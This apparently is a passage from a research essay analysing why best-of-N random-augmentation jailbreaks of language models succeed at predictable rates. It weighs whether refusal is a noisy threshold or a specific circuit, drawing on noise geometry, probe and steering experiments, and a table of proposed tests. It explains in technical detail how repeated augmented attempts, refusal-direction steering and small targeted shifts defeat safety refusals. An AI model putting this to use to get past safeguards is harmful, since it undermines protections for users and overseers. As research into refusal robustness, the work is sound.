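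These depths overlap with the layers where Biroli's probe worked best, but the attacks were targeted, and random edits may rarely have the same effect. Biroli tested character edits on one model and found that the two barriers had the same kinds of distribution as before, but didn't report probe or intervention results for those edits. The probe results come from one researcher's work on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the intervention results come from only the smallest of these models. Repeating both experiments with ordinary text edits, and with labels for refusal instead of harm, would show whether altered letters change the same late activations as the noise, and whether those activations determine refusal or only how a judge rates the answer.

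## Whether the scaling favours a threshold over a circuit

It is tempting to argue directly from the success of random augmentation to a noisy threshold. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Random changes carry no information about the model's internals.
2. If refusal failed only when something disabled a specific mechanism, uninformed changes would almost never succeed.
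3. They do succeed, at predictable rates.
4. So refusal is a noisy threshold decision and not a circuit.

Hughes and colleagues come close to premise 1 when they credit the attack's success to the variance it adds to the input rather than to particular augmentations, but they don't draw this conclusion. The conclusion depends mostly on premise 2, which is false in general.

### Premise 1: random changes are uninformed

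The attack does not use the model's internals or information from its earlier failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues did little to optimise their choice of augmentations, and they found almost no pattern in the augmented prompts that worked.

But the people who design augmentations use general knowledge of language models to choose changes that keep a request readable while making it unlike most of the text in safety training. One would expect refusal to be weak on such requests. Biroli also tuned the noise for each model without knowing its internals, but this tuning guaranteed that random noise would succeed at a noticeable rate.

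Each attempt is uninformed, but picking out the one success among thousands uses the judge's verdicts. If only one direction in the noise affects refusal, the most extreme of 10,000 random draws lies about 3.9 standard deviations along it. An optimiser given that direction could have added the same amount deliberately. Repeated attempts with a judge are therefore a slow search, and premise 1 is true only of individual attempts.

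### Premise 2: a specific mechanism would survive

The best experimental support for this premise comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that an optimised suffix suppressed the refusal direction while random suffixes of the same length did not. The premise also has a mathematical intuition behind it. In a space of 40,000 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, with typically only about 1/200 of its length along that direction. A random change should therefore barely affect any particular component.

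The phrase "almost never" in premise 2 is too vague. In the threshold fit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a typical request gets through about once in 400 attempts, which many people would call almost never. Premise 2 conflicts with the results only if a specific mechanism would fail so rarely that even 10,000 attempts would seldom be enough. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would be low enough, since 10,000 attempts would then produce a success less than 10% of the time.

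A compact, specific mechanism can still be unreliable enough for random changes to defeat it. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a detector recognises any of three words in it, and random changes make each word unrecognisable in one in ten versions. If this happens independently for each word, the detector misses all three in one in 1,000 versions. At least one of 10,000 random versions would then almost certainly get past it.

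### Noise and distance

Research on image classifiers offers a more general version of this objection. A tiny change designed to fool a classifier can make it mislabel a picture, while random noise many times larger usually has no effect. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both results come from the same boundary, though they look like evidence of two different weaknesses.

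To apply their reasoning to refusal, picture each input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a boundary that separates the inputs a model refuses from those it answers. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation s in every dimension. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters, and that part has standard deviation s however many dimensions there are. If the noise crosses the boundary with probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance of

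D = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. At a success rate of 1%, D is 2.33s.

The noise as a whole is far longer than that, because it also has a component in every other dimension. In n dimensions its typical length is s√n. The smaller Qwen model represents each token with about 2,000 numbers, so noise on a 20-token request has about 40,000 dimensions and a length of about 200s. A change aimed straight at the boundary would need only 2.33/200, or about 1.2%, of the noise's length. For a request that succeeds once in a million attempts, the figure is 2.4%.

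So a targeted attack that succeeds with a small change may be crossing the same boundary as a random attack that occasionally succeeds with a huge one. The formula applies however the boundary is implemented, whether crossing it means switching off a detector or pushing a sum of evidence below a threshold. Premise 2 holds if the boundary is more than about four standard deviations of the noise away, and fails if it is closer. Knowing whether refusal depends on a specific mechanism doesn't tell us whether the boundary is that far away.

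The suffix contrast fits this picture, because an average over random suffixes would hide a rare success.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already shown that random noise in n dimensions must be about √n times as long as the shortest effective change, provided the boundary curves little. They also covered the continuous range between random and targeted attacks. For example, an attacker who can search for the best change within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest.

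Biroli gives the closest example in a language model. The strongest steering changed the noise by less than 2% of its length, but it worked where random shifts of the same size did not. The steered noise was exactly as probable as the original draw, so an attacker could have drawn it by chance.

### Two results that don't need a flat boundary

The distance from the original input to the boundary equals D only if the boundary is flat. Two related results hold for a boundary of any shape if the noise is Gaussian.

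The first concerns how much a directed change can help an attacker who also uses noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a fixed shift of length L can raise the success rate under the same noise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + L/s)

The shift must be at least as long as D to raise the probability to one half. The proof works by finding the classifier on which a shift helps most, which is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The result holds for any classifier, even one with random outputs, so it also covers a model that samples its answers. Cohen and colleagues used it to build a smoothing defence that is provably safe against shorter shifts.

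The other result limits how isolated the successes can be. Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that at least half of all noisy versions lie within D of an error. For refusal, suppose that sampling noise is off and 1% of a request's noisy versions get through. Then at least half of the versions are within 2.33s of one that gets through, although each version is about 200s from the original request.

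Premise 2 relies on a specific mechanism having a few tiny gaps, far from almost everything a random change could reach. This theorem rules that out for any request on which Gaussian noise succeeds at a measurable rate, whether the mechanism is a circuit or a threshold.

### Where the boundary may not be flat

For several image classifiers, the distance from most test images to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image was misclassified 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For one photograph, noise with a typical length of 31.4 caused a particular wrong label 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189.

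The formula can be misleading, as the same photograph shows. When the search could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of only 0.024. A classifier has a boundary for each wrong label, and random noise may not reveal the nearest one. A language model could likewise have several regions of failure, and targeted attacks could reach one that random augmentation seldom finds.

Curvature is another problem, because the noise moves a point much farther along the boundary than towards it. Suppose the boundary bends the same way in every direction, with a radius of 20,000s. Although this is a hundred times the length of the noise, over a distance of 200s the boundary still bends by 200²/(2 × 20,000) = 1 standard deviation of the noise. Depending on which way it bends, a success rate of 1% would become about 9% or 0.04%.

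Training can also break the link between resisting targeted changes and resisting random noise. Ford and colleagues examined a digit classifier trained to resist small targeted changes. Under random noise it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. It had apparently learned to round its inputs, which removes small changes but not large ones. A language model trained only against targeted attacks could likewise resist those attacks but handle random changes poorly.

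Biroli's runs at six noise strengths allow a rough test on a language model. If the boundary is flat, D should stay the same as the noise gets stronger. The table shows the result of applying the formula to the median success rate across 100 requests to the smaller Qwen model.

| Noise strength (weakest = 1) | Median success rate | Implied distance, in standard deviations of the weakest noise |
|---|---|---|
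| 1 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 3.2 |
| 1.6 | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 3.2% | 4.6 |
| 3.2 | 3.9% | 5.6 |

Over the first four strengths, the success rate rises 45-fold while the implied distance hardly changes. The formula fits better than I expected for a network with 36 layers, but it breaks down at higher strengths, where the noise ruins the request. The labels come from Granite and are unreliable, so some of the agreement may be luck.

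The steering experiment gives a second check that doesn't depend on a judge. If the probe's reading were a linear function of the noise, shifting the noise by one standard deviation in the most effective direction would raise the reading by one of its own standard deviations. Biroli measured a rise of 1.03 for that shift, but only 1.68 for a shift of two standard deviations and 2.84 for a shift of four. The reading therefore looks roughly linear close to a typical noisy version of a request and less so further out, where the hardest requests would have to cross the threshold.

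These results don't transfer neatly to scrambled letters, because the formulas describe noise added to vectors, and text can't be changed by an amount 1.2% as large as scrambling a word. The closest counterpart in text would be that editing a few well-chosen characters works as well as a random version that alters many and happens to succeed. That seems likely, but the geometry doesn't prove it.

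### Premise 3: predictable success

Hughes and colleagues make forecasts that support this premise well. They also suggest that the attack may eventually jailbreak any request, although they want tests at much larger N first.

However, predictability is weak evidence about causes. Forecasting an attack requires each request's success rate to stay constant and the mix of success rates across requests to have a regular shape. A detector that always misses one version in 400 meets the first condition as well as a threshold does.

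The premise is also too strong if "predictable" means that a fixed power law holds, because the exponent drifted in Biroli's long runs. This drift doesn't help the mechanism account, since both accounts allow it, but it does mean that the regularity of the curve adds little to the fact that random changes sometimes work.

### Step 4: circuits can have thresholds

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would rest on a false choice between a threshold and a circuit, because a threshold describes what a system decides and when, while a circuit describes the parts that make the decision.

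Suppose that, on a harmful request, three attention heads add 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 to the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total is above 3. The total is 4.5, a margin of 1.5. If a random change scrambles the word that the first head responds to, and that head's contribution drops to 0.3, the total falls to 2.8 and the model answers. An interpretability researcher would say that the first head failed, while someone using signal detection theory would say that noise pushed the evidence below the threshold. Both would be right, and neither description is more basic for every purpose.

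Something like this probably happens in real models, since changing their activations along a direction changes whether they refuse, and a set of components could well produce those activations.

This reply has limits, because not every mechanism can be usefully described as a threshold. Imagine a filter that refuses only requests whose exact wording is on a list. One could calculate a "margin" for each request from how often random changes get it past the filter, but that margin would predict nothing else. The threshold account is informative only if the margin estimated in one experiment also predicts the results of others.

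### One variable or many routes

There is still disagreement about how refusal fails. One view is that every successful version of a prompt pushes the same internal quantity past the same threshold. The other is that refusal has many separate weak points, and different versions exploit different ones.

If there are K independent routes to failure, with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

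p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

When the probabilities are small, this is roughly their sum. A hundred routes, each with a probability of one in 10,000, therefore give a success rate of about 1%, the same as a single route with a probability of 1%.

The two cases also differ little in their geometry. The nearest failure is 2.3s away with a single flat boundary and 3.7s away with a hundred flat boundaries in different directions. In 40,000 dimensions, those distances are 1.2% and 1.9% of the length of the noise.

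The difference matters much more to someone trying to fix the model. If there is one shared variable, raising every margin by 1.4s cuts a 1% success rate to about 0.01%, whereas repairing one of a hundred equal routes prevents only one success in a hundred.

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions that appear to be independent, which is evidence for several routes. The separation of harmfulness from refusal is also evidence for this. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, takes that separation to mean that a model may still register harm when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

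On the other hand, Biroli trained a single probe across many requests, and steering the noise along its direction changed the success rate on average. Many different input patterns may therefore act through one quantity late in the computation. Biroli recalculated the most effective change in the noise for each version, so the result doesn't depend on all requests sharing a weakness at the input. The experiment doesn't show that every success passes through that quantity, since more than 60% of answers remained unflagged even under the strongest steering.

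I suspect that an input can lower the evidence for refusing in many ways, but that the model acts on that evidence in only a few places. This would make both accounts partly right, and it would explain why a detailed search for patterns in successful augmentations finds so little while a probe near the end of the network finds a lot. But the evidence that these places are few comes from small models and a poor judge.

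### How much the spread of difficulty explains

The scaling curve alone cannot show whether refusal comes from a threshold or a set of detectors. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the curve depends only on how single-attempt success rates vary across requests, and for any threshold model one can construct a set of detectors with exactly the same chance of missing each request.

It also explains why similar curves appear when models attempt mathematics problems, which the other two answers don't predict. An image classifier's failure rate can also vary widely from one input to another. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy pictures and measured its error rate on noisy copies of each test image. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000, so the errors didn't come from just a handful of unusually difficult pictures.

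Distance from a threshold could explain the spread, but the number of words a detector can recognise in each request would explain it equally well. A defender of the threshold account can reasonably argue that the spread needs explaining, but this is a new argument that needs evidence from outside the curve.

Success rates can be informative when researchers change one thing and keep the requests the same, even though the deflationary answer is right about the shape of a single curve. In the table of noise strengths, for example, each success rate on its own fits any account. But the distance is nearly constant across four of them, which a flat boundary predicts and a set of arbitrary detectors doesn't.

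### Observations that would separate the answers

In the table below, the threshold column assumes one shared quantity with unbounded noise, and the mechanism column assumes separate components that can each fail. Looser versions of both accounts could fit more results. "Either" means that someone who thinks the scaling is no evidence has no reason to expect one result more than the other.

| Observation | Noisy threshold | Specific mechanisms | Scaling is no evidence |
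|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without refusal give the same curve | Not predicted | Not predicted | Expected |
| Models with equal exponents on the same requests | Similar spread of margins relative to the noise | Similar spread of miss rates | Internals need not be similar |
| Moderately stronger noise, same requests | Margins shrink in proportion to the noise | Change depends on what each component detects | Either |
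| A stricter system prompt | All margins rise by the same amount | Requests that rely on the affected components change most | Either |
| Refusal-related activity across versions of one request | One continuous range, with successes at the low end | Separate groups for working and failed components | Either |
| Repairing one weak component | Fewer successes across most requests | Fewer successes only where that component had failed | Either |
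| Adding refusal evidence to a successful version | Refusal returns whichever component supplies it | Refusal returns only if the failed component recovers | Either |
| Extremely long runs | Every request eventually gets through | Some requests may never get through | Depends on the requests |

Adding refusal evidence back would be the most direct test, because it would show whether one component can replace another. If any large enough addition along a shared direction restored refusal, it would matter little which component had failed. If only one component could restore it, the request's margin would not be enough to explain the failure. Researchers would need successful jailbreaks of many different requests, since a handful might all have bypassed refusal in the same way.
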